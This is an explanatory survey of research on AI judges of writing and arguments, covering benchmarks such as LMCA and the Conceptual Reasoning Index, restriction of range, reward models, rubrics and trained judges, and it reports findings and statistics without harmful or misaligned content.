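In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues combined LMCA with two other tests to form the Conceptual Reasoning Index. LMCA makes up 60% of the index, and the other two tests make up 20% each. ACCoRD checks whether a model's answers are logically consistent. For example, a model shouldn't say that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, mostly about situations in which someone can predict a model's choices or the model interacts with copies of itself.

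Random guessing scores 0 on the index. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 73.6 ± 2.1. The researchers estimate that the best achievable score is about 91, since a perfect judge would get about 85 on LMCA and 100 on each of the other tests (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91). Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, with no sign of levelling off. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that in about August 2027, LMCA will start to become too easy to distinguish between the best models.

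The index probably overstates how close the best models are to the ceiling at judging arguments. Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the DTBench questions right. If Opus 5 did about as well, its average on the other two tests, using the index's weights, was in the high 60s, against a ceiling of about 89. Consistency is also only indirect evidence of good judgement, because a model can be consistent and still be wrong.

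For the index, the researchers now measure LMCA performance by correlation instead of ranking error. According to Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, the score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Like the ranking error, this score doesn't penalise a judge for being harsh.

Unlike the ranking error, the new measure pools the critiques of all positions. This lets the researchers use positions with only one critique, but it may also make style more useful as a shortcut. If a position has only weak AI-written critiques, a judge that recognises them as AI-written can do better on the new measure by giving them all low scores, which wouldn't help it on the ranking error. Nobody has reported how much of the models' progress comes from this.

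Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, produced the index with Anthropic, which makes Claude. Two of its six authors work at Anthropic, and the highest-scoring model is also Anthropic's. Those ties are a reason to want an independent replication, though nothing in the published method obviously favours Claude.

### What agreement with a few experts can show

The experts agreed with each other more than GPT-5, the best 2025 model, agreed with them. Three of the experts each rated more than 100 critiques that Emery Cooper had also rated. The researchers measured the average difference in scores, giving half the weight to the overall score and the rest to the other dimensions. The three experts' ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 to 0.159. GPT-5's differed by 0.204 to 0.211 on the same critiques.

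In a more careful test, four experts rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They then spent seven to eight hours in meetings discussing their disagreements, with instructions not to change a rating just because others disagreed. By the end, each expert's ratings differed from the group's average by 0.058 to 0.069, while GPT-5's differed by 0.169. The experts look somewhat more consistent here than they would alone, since they had heard each other's arguments and each expert's own ratings were part of the average. But even their first ratings, which differed from the final average by 0.081 to 0.127, were closer to it than GPT-5's.

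The experts largely agreed on how strong one critique was, even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was true. This is good evidence for the idea behind the dataset, because their ratings would have differed if they had judged the critique by whether they liked its conclusion.

Three large disagreements remained, one of which shows a limit of the approach. The position is that lack of money doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique is that someone born without legs and someone whose government removed their legs at birth must be equally free to walk, since both live with the same constraint. Emery Cooper gave the critique 0.35 overall, and three other experts gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. Careful reading can't settle how good the critique is, because that depends on how compelling the comparison feels.

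So agreeing with the experts means different things for different critiques. In the Aunt Dahlia case, readers can check for themselves that premise 1 only reports a belief, so a judge that gives the critique 0.9 has made a mistake, whoever the experts are. In the missing-legs case, a judge that disagrees with Emery Cooper may simply have different intuitions. The experts also found scores between about 0.2 and 0.8 harder to pin down than scores near the ends, so a judge's errors in that range are weaker evidence of poor judgement.

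The estimated ceiling of 85 on LMCA doesn't fully account for this. A correlation of 0.85 between perfect scores and the experts' ratings would mean that about 72% of the variation in the ratings (0.85²) reflects real differences in quality. But the researchers estimated the ceiling from how closely the experts agree with each other, which treats anything they agree on as quality. If all the experts overrated a style of argument popular among decision theorists, a judge that didn't would score lower. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that different raters might have produced different results.

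The published results also don't show whether AI judges are better at spotting false claims than at recognising which claims matter. The experts rate correctness separately, but the ranking error and the index use only the overall score. Correctness makes up a tenth of the measure used to compare the experts. Opus 4 got both correctness and strength wrong in the Aunt Dahlia case, but that is one example. The researchers could compare the two dimensions using the existing ratings.

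These questions also affect other research, because researchers have begun to use LMCA as an answer key. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) used a version with 763 critiques and one expert's ratings to check whether training a model to avoid risk had changed its reasoning. Any blind spot of that expert would carry over into the paper's results.

### What ordinary listeners think of a speech

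A larger study, *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025), tested 23 language models on 631 speeches of about 600 words each, on topics such as whether to ban anonymous posts online. Expert debaters had given 152 of the speeches, and older computer systems had produced the rest, some by joining together arguments that people had written. Fifteen online workers, rather than a few experts, had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side.

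The larger models ranked the speeches fairly similarly to the human raters, while models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did consistently worse. Some models, including Qwen 2.5 72B, agreed with individual raters more closely than the raters agreed with each other, which a judge can do by predicting the average opinion. The speeches came from sources of very different quality, so the test mostly measures whether a judge can tell much better speeches from much worse ones.

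The most informative result is for speeches by GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that these may flow better than speeches assembled from separate arguments, but argue less well. Qwen 2.5 72B gave them an average of about 1.5, almost two points lower than the human raters did. It wasn't harsh on every speech, since it gave the human debaters about 4, as people did. Other strong judges showed a similar pattern. If these judges had mainly rewarded fluency, they would probably have given GPT-2 higher scores. Here the human raters, rather than the AI judges, may have been too easily impressed. However, GPT-2's writing is much clumsier than what judges have to assess now.

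By contrast, when Sternlicht and colleagues had a newer model, GPT-4.1, write speeches on similar topics, the strongest judges rated them above the speeches by expert debaters. This could reflect the preference for AI prose that other studies found. The debaters were also at a disadvantage because the judges read transcripts of their recorded speeches, and a speech that works well aloud can seem loose or repetitive on the page.

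It's also possible that GPT-4.1's speeches are better. *This House Debates AI* describes 100 debates between Llama 3.1 405B and 20 experienced human debaters. Five independent raters scored each anonymised debate. Llama had a win rate of 51.2% and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters on average score. If a weaker model can debate about as well as experienced humans, a judge that prefers GPT-4.1's speeches isn't necessarily making a mistake.

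Neither result shows that the AI models' arguments were sound. The online workers in the larger study judged whether a speech was a good opening for its side, which it can be even if its main argument contains a mistake that listeners are unlikely to notice. The critique of Aunt Dahlia's first premise is clear, confident and aimed at the right target, so it might do very well in a debate.

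## Why can a judge grade accurately and still miss the work worth reading?

An AI ranking of contest essays correlated at 0.76 with the readers' ranking, yet many AI judges did little better than guessing when both texts in a pair were competent. An editor looking for a few essays to publish has to do both tasks: sort a large pile of mixed quality, then choose among many similarly good essays near the top. Part of the difficulty is arithmetic and would affect a human judge just as much. The rest may come from what AI judges notice, whose taste they learned, and what they know.

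### Few essays are worth reading

A judge has the same trouble when good essays are rare as when bad ones are. If a website receives 1,000 essays and 10 are worth reading, an AI judge that passes 90% of the good essays and 5% of the rest will pass 9 good essays and about 50 others. Only about 15% of the essays it recommends are good.

A judge that passes 90% of good essays and rejects 95% of the others scores well on pairwise accuracy, the usual measure. Given one good essay and one other, it passes only the good one 85.5% of the time (0.9 × 0.95). It gives both the same verdict 14% of the time, and counting these ties as half right brings its pairwise accuracy to 92.5%. But if a website received 10,000 essays and only 10 were good, the judge would pass 9 good essays and about 500 others. Less than 2% of the essays it recommended would be good, even though its pairwise accuracy would still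 be 92.5%.

The judge would still save an editor a lot of work, because reading the 59 essays it passes in the pile of 1,000 would turn up nine of the ten good ones. A judge that gives scores can also be stricter than one that only passes or fails. Suppose such a judge orders the same share of pairs correctly, 92.5%, and the scores of good essays and of the others follow bell curves of equal width. Then about three of its ten highest-scoring essays would be good in the pile of 1,000, and one or two in the pile of 10,000.

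Philosophy bear suggests using AI judges to recommend essays from the top 5%, 10% or 20% of submissions. If only 1% of submissions are worth reading, four in five of the essays in the top 5% won't be, even if the judge ranks them perfectly. His own test was easier because five of the 57 essays, about 9%, were finalists. He expects the correlation to rise on a site like Substack, where he thinks quality varies more than it does among contest entrants. That is plausible, but good essays are probably rarer there too, so the recommendations could get worse even as the correlation improved.

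The rarity of good essays can't explain why a judge does badly on pairs that researchers have already chosen, because the number of other essays in the pile doesn't affect those comparisons.

### The best essays are close in quality

A judge's errors matter more when the essays are similar. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.8 with it. Each score is then 0.8 times the essay's quality, plus unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Now suppose an editor keeps only the strongest essays, and their quality has a standard deviation of 0.3. Quality now contributes only 0.24 to the spread of the scores, while the noise still contributes 0.6. If $r$ is the original correlation and $u$ is the share of the spread that remains, the new correlation is:

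$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}} = \frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{\sqrt{1 - 0.64 + 0.64 \times 0.09}} \approx 0.37$$

Statisticians call this restriction of range. Under the normal model, the judge's pairwise accuracy falls from about 80% to about 62%, although the judge has not changed. If quality follows a bell curve, the best 1% of essays would have a remaining spread of roughly 0.3. Among the best 10%, the correlation would be about 0.48.

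Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how much less a judge's scores agree with reference scores when it compares answers to the same request. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 requests from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. All four answers came from Llama models, and two came from the same model with the same instructions, so many of them were probably similar. The judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same request. The judge picked the best of the four 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Its choices achieved 21% of the improvement over random selection that a perfect judge would have achieved.

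The formula predicts most of this. Only 19% of the variance in the reference scores was between answers to the same request, so the spread of scores within a request was about 0.44 times the overall spread (√0.19). Starting from the overall correlation of 0.47, the formula gives 0.23, slightly lower than the correlation Landesberg found. The judge seems to have been no worse at close comparisons than its overall correlation implied.

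The judge's coarse scoring made things worse. It could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and two thirds of the pairs of answers to the same request tied. Landesberg gives an example in which the best of four answers is worth 0.90 and the others about 0.69. If the judge gives all four the same score, the choice is random and the expected quality is 0.74.

When Landesberg showed GPT-5 two answers together and asked which was better, it chose one in almost every case. On pairs where it had given both answers the same score separately, its choice agreed with the reference 78.5% of the time, so it could often detect a difference that its scores didn't show. Philosophy bear's judges also avoided the ends of their scale, although he told them in the prompt that this was an error. But Landesberg took the reference scores from an earlier project and didn't check them, and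 direct comparison helped less consistently in stricter tests with four answers.

Human reviewers have similar trouble. In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, sent 10% of the submitted papers to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) followed up the papers and found no correlation between reviewers' scores and citations among those accepted. Scores did correlate with citations among rejected papers, and *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) gives that correlation as 0.22. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

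Restriction of range probably explains part of this, because the conference accepted only about a quarter of the papers, and scores varied less among those. If the scores followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.22 among the rejected papers would fall only to about 0.15 among the accepted ones. Citations also depend on things other than quality, such as how well known the authors are.

The committees' decisions are weaker evidence for the conclusion than they seem. When one committee accepted a paper, the other agreed about 50% of the time (25% by chance), and when one rejected a paper, the other agreed about 80% of the time (75% by chance). Both committees had to accept about the same number of papers, so the two figures largely measure the same disagreement and can't show which kind of paper was easier to identify.

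The conference repeated the experiment in 2021. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that different reviewers would again have replaced about half of the accepted papers, and that accepting fewer papers would make the outcomes more arbitrary. This fits the formula, because a stricter cut-off falls among papers that differ less.

The formula assumes that a judge's noise is the same size at every level of quality. It also predicts that accuracy will fall towards 50% but not below it, so it can't explain why o3 did worse than chance on Chinese creative writing. Restriction of range alone also can't explain why most judges were close to guessing on English pairs that one small reward model usually got right.

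### An error is in one place, and an insight isn't

Suppose essay A says that fares pay for 60% of a city's bus service, but the city's accounts show 20%. A judge can quote that sentence, and anyone can check it. Everything in essay B is true, but the essay as a whole adds nothing to what readers already believed, so the judge has no single sentence to quote as the fault.

The merit of essay A is spread out in the same way. No single sentence in it is surprising. Its merit depends on how it connects who would ride free buses, what the city wants from them and what else the money could buy, and on whether readers had already made that connection. A judge that checked both essays paragraph by paragraph for mistakes would probably prefer essay B, since essay A makes claims that could be wrong.

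Annotators agree more easily about errors than about insights, so training labels for errors are more consistent. The Korean raters who marked student and AI essays agreed far less about creativity than about the total score.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, found that a text can improve on one criterion while getting worse overall. They trained small models to write stories, rewarding each model on a single criterion such as plot coherence or character development. The stories improved on that criterion throughout the 200 training steps, but their overall quality improved for about 100 steps and then declined. A judge that checked only that criterion would have missed the decline. This evidence is indirect, because ordinary writers wouldn't push a story towards one criterion the way the training did.

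The Aunt Dahlia example from LMCA, the dataset of rated critiques, is evidence against the idea that judges are generally good at catching local errors and bad at assessing whole arguments. Claude Opus 4 correctly rated how central the critique was to the position, which requires understanding the position as a whole, but missed a mistake about one line.

A language model doesn't have to judge piece by piece either, since it processes the whole essay. The prompt in the Astral Codex Ten test asked for an overall impression, and the scores matched readers' ratings well. A prompt could also ask the judge to state in one sentence what a transport planner would learn from the essay. For essay B, an accurate answer would be "nothing". But to answer accurately, the judge has to know what transport planners already think, which isn't in the essay.

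### Labels record average taste

A reward model trained on pairwise choices or average ratings can score an essay that a minority loves below one that most people mildly prefer. With average ratings, for example, if 20 of 100 readers give an essay a 10 because it changed how they think, and the other 80 give it a 4 because the subject bores them, it averages 5.2 and ranks below an essay that everyone gives a 6.

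*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) describes a dataset in which many people rated different answers to the same open-ended questions. For some pairs of answers, the ratings were spread almost evenly from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. A single label for such a pair would be close to arbitrary. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that half of the variation in NeurIPS reviewers' scores was subjective, and they warn against trying to remove the subjective part.

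A judge can also miss merit because it is rare in the training data, even if every annotator recognises it. Suppose that in 50 of 10,000 training pairs, one essay is insightful and the other isn't. A model that ignored insight and guessed on those 50 would get about 25 wrong, which lowers its accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point. It could gain much more by getting slightly better at judging clarity, which matters in thousands of pairs.

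If judges had learned only a bland average, they should also give risky essays middling scores. Philosophy bear tested this in a small exploratory check. When essays broke with the normal form of a review, the AI judges' scores became more extreme in both directions. When essays made bold claims, readers' scores became somewhat more extreme, and the models' scores moved the same way but less. The difference between readers and models wasn't statistically significant in either case, so the check doesn't confirm the averaging explanation or do much to rule it out.

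Averaging also cancels out moods and misreadings, so a mean of many ratings is a better measure of whatever merit readers do agree on. An editor can ask a prompted judge to assess an essay for a particular kind of reader. Philosophy bear suggests recommending essays based on what each person has liked before, which could bring an unusual essay to the few people who would love it, but warns that this could create echo chambers.

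### Judging an answer without knowing it

A judge may be unable to assess work that it couldn't have done itself. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Free Labels* with 200 questions. Professionals in business and finance wrote 160 questions about their field, with reference answers, which took about an hour per question. The other 40 were maths and reasoning questions from an older benchmark. Six language models answered all 200, and three people marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect. A single mistake made an answer incorrect.

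One question concerns what a company should report at the end of December for a two-year telephone lease that starts in April and costs $21,000 in three unequal payments. The lease costs $10,500 a year, so nine months cost $7,875. The company has paid only $3,000 by then, so it also has to record the remaining $4,875 as an expense it still owes. Someone who believes that a company's expense is whatever it has paid so far would answer $3,000, and would probably mark the correct answer wrong.

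The researchers then used five of the models as judges. Each judge saw a correct and an incorrect answer and had to choose the correct one. The table shows each judge's agreement with the human markers as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance. The table separates questions the judge had answered correctly itself from those it hadn't.

| Judge | Could answer, no model answer given | Could answer, expert's answer given | Couldn't answer, no model answer given | Couldn't answer, expert's answer given |
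|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.91 | -0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.56 |

Without help, every judge did much worse on the questions it couldn't answer. An expert's answer restored most of the agreement, so the judges could compare two answers well enough once they knew what a correct one looked like. They did worse because they lacked that knowledge, not because the questions are hard for anyone to mark.

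Having the judge write its own answer first didn't solve the problem. GPT-4o's kappa rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on the questions it could answer, but if anything fell on the others, from 0.30 to 0.16. The same could happen with judges like those in *RM-R1*, which solve a maths problem themselves before they evaluate anyone else's solution.

The reference answers had to be correct, but experts didn't have to write them. GPT-4o answers that people had checked worked nearly as well as those written by experts. Slightly wrong reference answers did more harm than answers to unrelated questions. This matters in practice because Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4 answers supplied with the older benchmark were wrong or had faulty reasoning.

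These judges are now old, and current models could surely answer many more of the questions. That would help them as judges, but the same weakness could reappear on questions that are hard for them. The study also measures correctness in a field with agreed answers, so its results may transfer only partly to essays. A judge can follow the argument in essay A even if it would never have thought of it. But whether free fares really attract walkers is a factual question, and there the judge is in the same position as GPT-4o grading a lease question it can't answer.

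### Is judging easier than producing?

People who use AI judges often assume that recognising good work is easier than producing it. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives sudoku as an example. A puzzle can take an hour to solve, but checking a finished grid only requires looking for repeats in 27 rows, columns and boxes. A mathematical proof may also take years to find, but a proof checker can quickly confirm one that is fully formal.

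Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of problems, such as Sudoku, whose solutions a program can check quickly. Most believe some of these problems are much harder to solve than to check, though nobody has proved it. But we can learn little from Sudoku about tasks outside NP, and nobody has a quick procedure for checking whether an essay is worth reading.

Wei's other example is less clear-cut. He argues that engineers need years to write the code for a site like Instagram, while anyone can quickly see whether it works. A few minutes of clicking will show that the photos load, but not that the passwords are safe. An expert may need longer to establish that than it took to write that part of the code.

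*The Future of Facts* (2026) compares judging to picking a name from a list, which people can often do even when they can't recall the name. The paper also cites evidence that language models can prefer a stronger model's work to their own without being able to match it. Philosophy bear's chess example makes the same point about people.

Motwani and colleagues tested the idea in fiction. A small model wrote several stories for the same prompt and compared every pair, and the researchers kept the one that won most often. GPT-5.2, which they treated as the ground truth, preferred the chosen stories to single drafts more than half the time. The advantage grew with the number of drafts and was greater for a model with 8 billion parameters than for one with 4 billion. They then trained the 4-billion-parameter model using its own comparisons. Three professional annotators preferred the trained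 model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

The human result is the more convincing one, since GPT-5.2 might share the small model's tastes. It shows that the model's judgements contained something useful that its average draft lacked. But the researchers define the gap between judging and producing in a way that is very easy to satisfy:

$$\text{average quality of the chosen draft} - \text{average quality of one draft} > 0$$

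A judge whose scores had a correlation of just 0.1 with quality would still gain about 0.14 standard deviations in quality by choosing from eight drafts. That counts as a gap, though few people would call it good judgement. The model also wrote every story it chose from, so the test doesn't show that it can recognise anything better than its own best work. After training, it still lost to an untrained model with 14 billion parameters 72% of the time. People also helped it by giving it a written list of criteria.

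Using an AI judge to choose among stories may bring little improvement, even if the judge was trained on thousands of them. Fein and colleagues found this when their best reward model picked among AI-written stories.

Checking is easy when someone has already said what to check for. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) points out that research on this subject almost always compares producing a solution with checking one against a given standard. Writing that standard is itself a form of production. The paper also cites a study in which language models were better at writing rules for testing software than at telling which rules were correct. For an essay on free buses, the standard might include "considers what else the money could buy". An editor who had never thought about that would leave it out, and essay B would pass.

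In one respect, judging an essay is harder than writing it. Suppose a woman counts the passengers at her local stop during a free-fare trial and notices that most of them used to walk. She can write this up without reading anything else, and it may be original by luck. A judge has to decide whether the observation is true, which the text can't settle, and whether it is new, which requires comparing it with what other people have written.

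Some parts of judging an essay seem easier than writing one, but others don't. Noticing that one paragraph is clearer than another is probably easier than writing the clearer one. But deciding whether an argument is true and new can take as much knowledge as making it, and sometimes more.

### Why don't AI models write more posts worth reading?

If AI judges can recognise excellent posts, a developer could have a model write thousands of drafts and publish only the best. In 2025, the blogger nostalgebraist asked in *When will LLMs become human level bloggers* why models that were so good at maths and coding weren't already writing posts that people wanted to read. Moderators on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI at length, usually removed AI-written posts because they were "generally not good enough". This was surprising because blogging looked easy for models. Posts are short, so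 a model doesn't have to sustain a long plot, and readers forgive mistakes if the idea is interesting. Models also learn from a great many blog posts.

One reader replied that AI models have nothing to say, and that a person has to find something out before writing a good post. A post like "Look at this weird rock I found" takes little reasoning, but the writer has to find the rock first. The same reader saw no reason in principle why a model couldn't investigate something, even with only internet access. Another reader found the first reader's explanation too mystical, and pointed out that many popular posts summarise other people's work, or come from reading a few articles on a neglected subject and thinking about them sensibly.

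If the first reader is right, better judges wouldn't help much. Suppose one draft in 10,000 contains a real discovery. The judge from the start of this section would pass that draft 90% of the time, but it would also pass about 500 drafts without a discovery, and it would still pass about 500 if none of the drafts contained one. Having the model read the records of a free-fare trial might do more good than generating another 10,000 drafts.

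Others argued that the standard for a post worth publishing rises as chatbots improve. Once anyone can get a competent explanation of bus subsidies from a chatbot, a post that offers the same explanation is no longer worth publishing, even if readers would have liked it in 2020. One reader predicted that LessWrong posts would come to mean "things we can't easily get from LLMs". By that definition, AI models could improve every year and never produce a post that qualifies. He suggested comparing their posts with human posts from a fixed year instead.

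He also disputed the premise, because he reads AI-written text constantly and often prefers it to summaries on LessWrong. But nostalgebraist was asking about something slightly different. People read a chatbot's answer because they have just asked a question, while a post has to interest people who didn't ask, and the same answer might bore them.

In *Where are all the banger blog posts?*, the blogger ianv compares writing with software. People can love an app whose code is merely passable, since they never see the code, but readers of a blog post see every word. This helps explain why clumsy AI prose puts people off, though they would probably tolerate some of it in a post with a real discovery.

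The scarcity of AI-written posts on LessWrong is now poor evidence about their quality. The site automatically rejects posts that score too high on a detector for unmarked AI text. In 2026, the moderators announced stricter enforcement in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, lowering the threshold and extending the check to established users. This check can reject an excellent post because of how it sounds. Readers may do the same, since many reportedly stop reading when they suspect that an AI model wrote a post.

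Some AI writing is popular when readers don't know AI was involved. In a comment on the announcement, one author objected that the new rules would require labeling several of their widely read posts as AI output. A model had helped substantially with all of them, and the author had edited some lightly and others heavily. Nobody has tested how popular those posts would have been with the label, or what the model would have written without the author's ideas.

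## Can better training, rubrics or outside help produce a better judge?

Fein and colleagues trained judges on tens of thousands of pairs of Reddit stories. The judges got better at predicting Reddit votes but hardly improved at other comparisons. Researchers have also tested how much a judge can learn from a small number of expert judgements, because these cost far more than votes.

### Learning from professional edits

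Chakrabarty and colleagues trained the Writing Quality Reward Model on 1,000 AI-written paragraphs and expert writers' edited versions of them. The model learned to pick the edited version from each pair and to predict each version's score from 1 to 10. An edited paragraph usually says much the same thing as the original, so the model can't easily learn to prefer a particular subject or plot.

The trained model averaged 74.3% over five sets of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Without training, GPT-4o averaged 40.9%, DeepSeek-R1 46.0% and o1 51.7%. Showing GPT-4o five examples raised its average only to 54.3%. OpenAI's o3 did better, and the table compares it with the trained model and a commercial AI detector.

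| Pairs to compare | Trained model | o3 | AI detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize-winning author and AI imitation | 99.8% | 67.7% | 100% |
| Longer pieces by people and AI models | 80.6% | 85.4% | 72.6% |
| AI drafts and expert edits | 72.6% | 41.4% | 56.5% |
| Prize-winning author and student imitation | 67.3% | 67.5% | 47.3% |
| Chatbot answers compared by the public | 51.0% | 59.6% | 48.4% |
| Average | 74.3% | 64.3% | 65.0% |

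The trained model leads o3 by 10 points on average, but it beats o3 on only two of the five sets. One is the AI imitations, where the detector does just as well by recognising AI text. The other is the drafts and edits, which come from the same collection as the training data. When both writers are human, the trained model does no better than o3. It seems to have learned to recognise the recurring faults of AI prose, which is useful, but there is little sign that it learned what makes one good human writer better than another.

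Chakrabarty and colleagues then used the model to improve AI drafts. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy, and specially trained versions of the same models edited each draft 20 times. Nine professional writers ranked the highest-scoring edit against the original draft and a randomly chosen edit. The highest-scoring edits had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edits and 2.26 for the original drafts.

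Overall, the writers agreed with the model's preferences 66% of the time. The model agreed with an individual writer about 80% of the time when two scores were more than three points apart, but only 55% of the time when they were within half a point. A developer could therefore trust the model when the gap is large and ask a person when it is small. However, the best few drafts will often have similar scores, so the model helps least in choosing among them.

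The researchers also thought that a model trained only on edited AI text wouldn't fully learn to reward better human writing. For a later analysis, they added 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors, all labelled 10, and 80 published paragraphs by creative writing students, all labelled 7.5. Labels like these can teach a model which kind of writer is usually better, but not which of an author's paragraphs is best.

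### Learning from expert ratings of arguments

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a similar attempt to build a judge of arguments. The researchers trained the language model Qwen 3.6-27B on expert ratings from LMCA, the dataset of critiques of philosophical and political positions.

Most prompted judges write out their reasoning before they give a score. To train a model to reason better in this way, the researchers would have needed examples of good written reasoning, but the experts had mostly recorded only scores. So the researchers asked for a single digit from 0 to 9, with no reasoning. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and they used the probabilities of the ten digits to calculate an average:

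$$\text{rating} = \sum_{k=0}^{9} k\,p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of digit $k$. If the model gives 3 a probability of 50%, 4 a probability of 30% and 5 a probability of 20%, its rating is 3.7. The rating can fall between whole digits, and the same critique always gets the same rating, so averaging repeated answers is unnecessary.

Training the model to match only this average would cause a problem. The model could get an average of 4.5 by giving 0 and 9 a probability of 50% each, although neither digit describes a middling critique. The researchers instead set a target probability $q_k$ for each digit, using a bell curve centred on the expert's rating $\mu$:

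$$q_k \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(k-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \text{loss} = -\sum_{k=0}^{9} q_k \log p_k$$

The width of the curve is $\sigma$. If the expert's rating corresponds to 4 and $\sigma$ is 1, the target is about 40% for 4, 24% each for 3 and 5, and 5% each for 2 and 6. Training therefore penalizes the model much less for a rating close to the expert's than for one far from it, which makes sense because the experts aren't certain of their exact ratings.

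The researchers split the critiques into training and test sets in five different ways. Three passes through the training data (epochs) lowered the model's ranking error on the test critiques in all five splits, closing about half of the gap between the untrained model and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger judge. On one split, they also trained a model for twelve epochs. The error there was 0.111 before training, 0.076 after three epochs and 0.053 after twelve. Halving the error with only 262 training critiques is impressive, but this result comes from a single split.

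Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. The table covers critiques from one test set that the expert scored 0.1 or less out of 1.

| Author of the worthless critique | Number of critiques | Average score before training | Scored 0.9 or more before training | Scored 0.9 or more after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

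Cooper and colleagues picked AI-written critiques that had fooled other judges, which may explain part of the gap between 29% and 10%, although they didn't pick them to fool this model. But the worthless human critiques also averaged 0.62 before training, so the untrained model scored bad arguments far too high whoever wrote them.

The researchers don't give the trained model's average score for these critiques, so some could still have scored 0.8. A model that simply marked everything lower would also have produced the two zeros, although that wouldn't have improved its ranking.

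Since most of the bad critiques in the dataset are AI-written, the model might have learned to mark down AI style instead of bad reasoning. The researchers tested it on reworded critiques and found that the improvement remained, so it doesn't depend on the exact wording. However, rewording barely changed the ratings even before training, so it may have left intact whatever made the untrained model rate critiques so highly. A stricter test would have an AI model rewrite the strong human critiques and people rewrite the weak AI ones, so that AI style no longer indicated a bad critique.

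Results on Mandarin translations were mixed. After three epochs, the trained model did worse than the untrained one on two of the five splits. On the split with longer training, the error fell from 0.098 before training to 0.055 after twelve epochs.

### What a rubric helps a judge notice

A developer can also try to improve a judge without training it, by giving it better criteria. Malaquias (2026) points out in *Prosa* that a judge giving one overall score has to combine many qualities, which only a strong judge can do reliably. A yes-or-no question about one quality should be easier. He describes Recursive Rubric Decomposition, which splits broad criteria into narrower ones, removes those that overlap and flags any that favour a weaker model's answers. Its developers report that the refined rubrics made judges more accurate on several open-ended tasks.

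Separate scores also make it easier to find a judge's weaknesses, which an overall score can hide. In a test described in *Autorubric* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash caught 70% of the answers that were too brief but only 14% of those that were too wordy.

But splitting up the wrong text can make a judge worse. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, gave judges a question, a complete reference answer and an answer that was either identical to the reference or contained about half of it. Some judges checked each claim in the answer, others gave one overall verdict using a rubric, and others checked whether the answer covered each claim in the reference. The table shows how many incomplete answers each judge identified.

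| Judge | Checked each claim in the answer | Gave an overall verdict | Checked each claim in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.5% | 70.0% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.0% | 46.5% | 87.0% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 12.5% | 45.5% | 74.5% |

Every claim in an incomplete answer can be true, so a judge that checks only those claims may find nothing wrong. On a different set of questions, where the bad answers were common misconceptions, checking the answer's claims worked at least as well as giving an overall verdict.

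These answers were artificial, and when Zhang tested the methods on 60 answers that he had labelled himself by a looser standard, the ranking of the first two reversed. More importantly for essays, the best method depends on a reference that lists everything a good answer should contain. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, cites a study in which criteria written for each question worked far better than generic ones. But even under these criteria, an essay gets no credit for a consideration that the person who wrote them never thought of.

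### Lawyers with and without a rubric

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared rubrics with direct comparison on 30 realistic legal tasks. For each task, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an excellent, a good and an intermediate analysis. Fifty-one lawyers judged the outputs. For each task, a lawyer either scored all three with a rubric written by legal experts or compared them in pairs.

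The lawyers put the better output first in 66.9% of direct comparisons, but gave it the higher rubric score only 54.2% of the time. When the researchers pooled the judgements for each task, the average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for direct comparison and 0.150 for rubrics. The difference looks much larger after pooling because about 17 lawyers compared each pair, and combining their judgements turns a modest individual advantage into a fairly reliable order.

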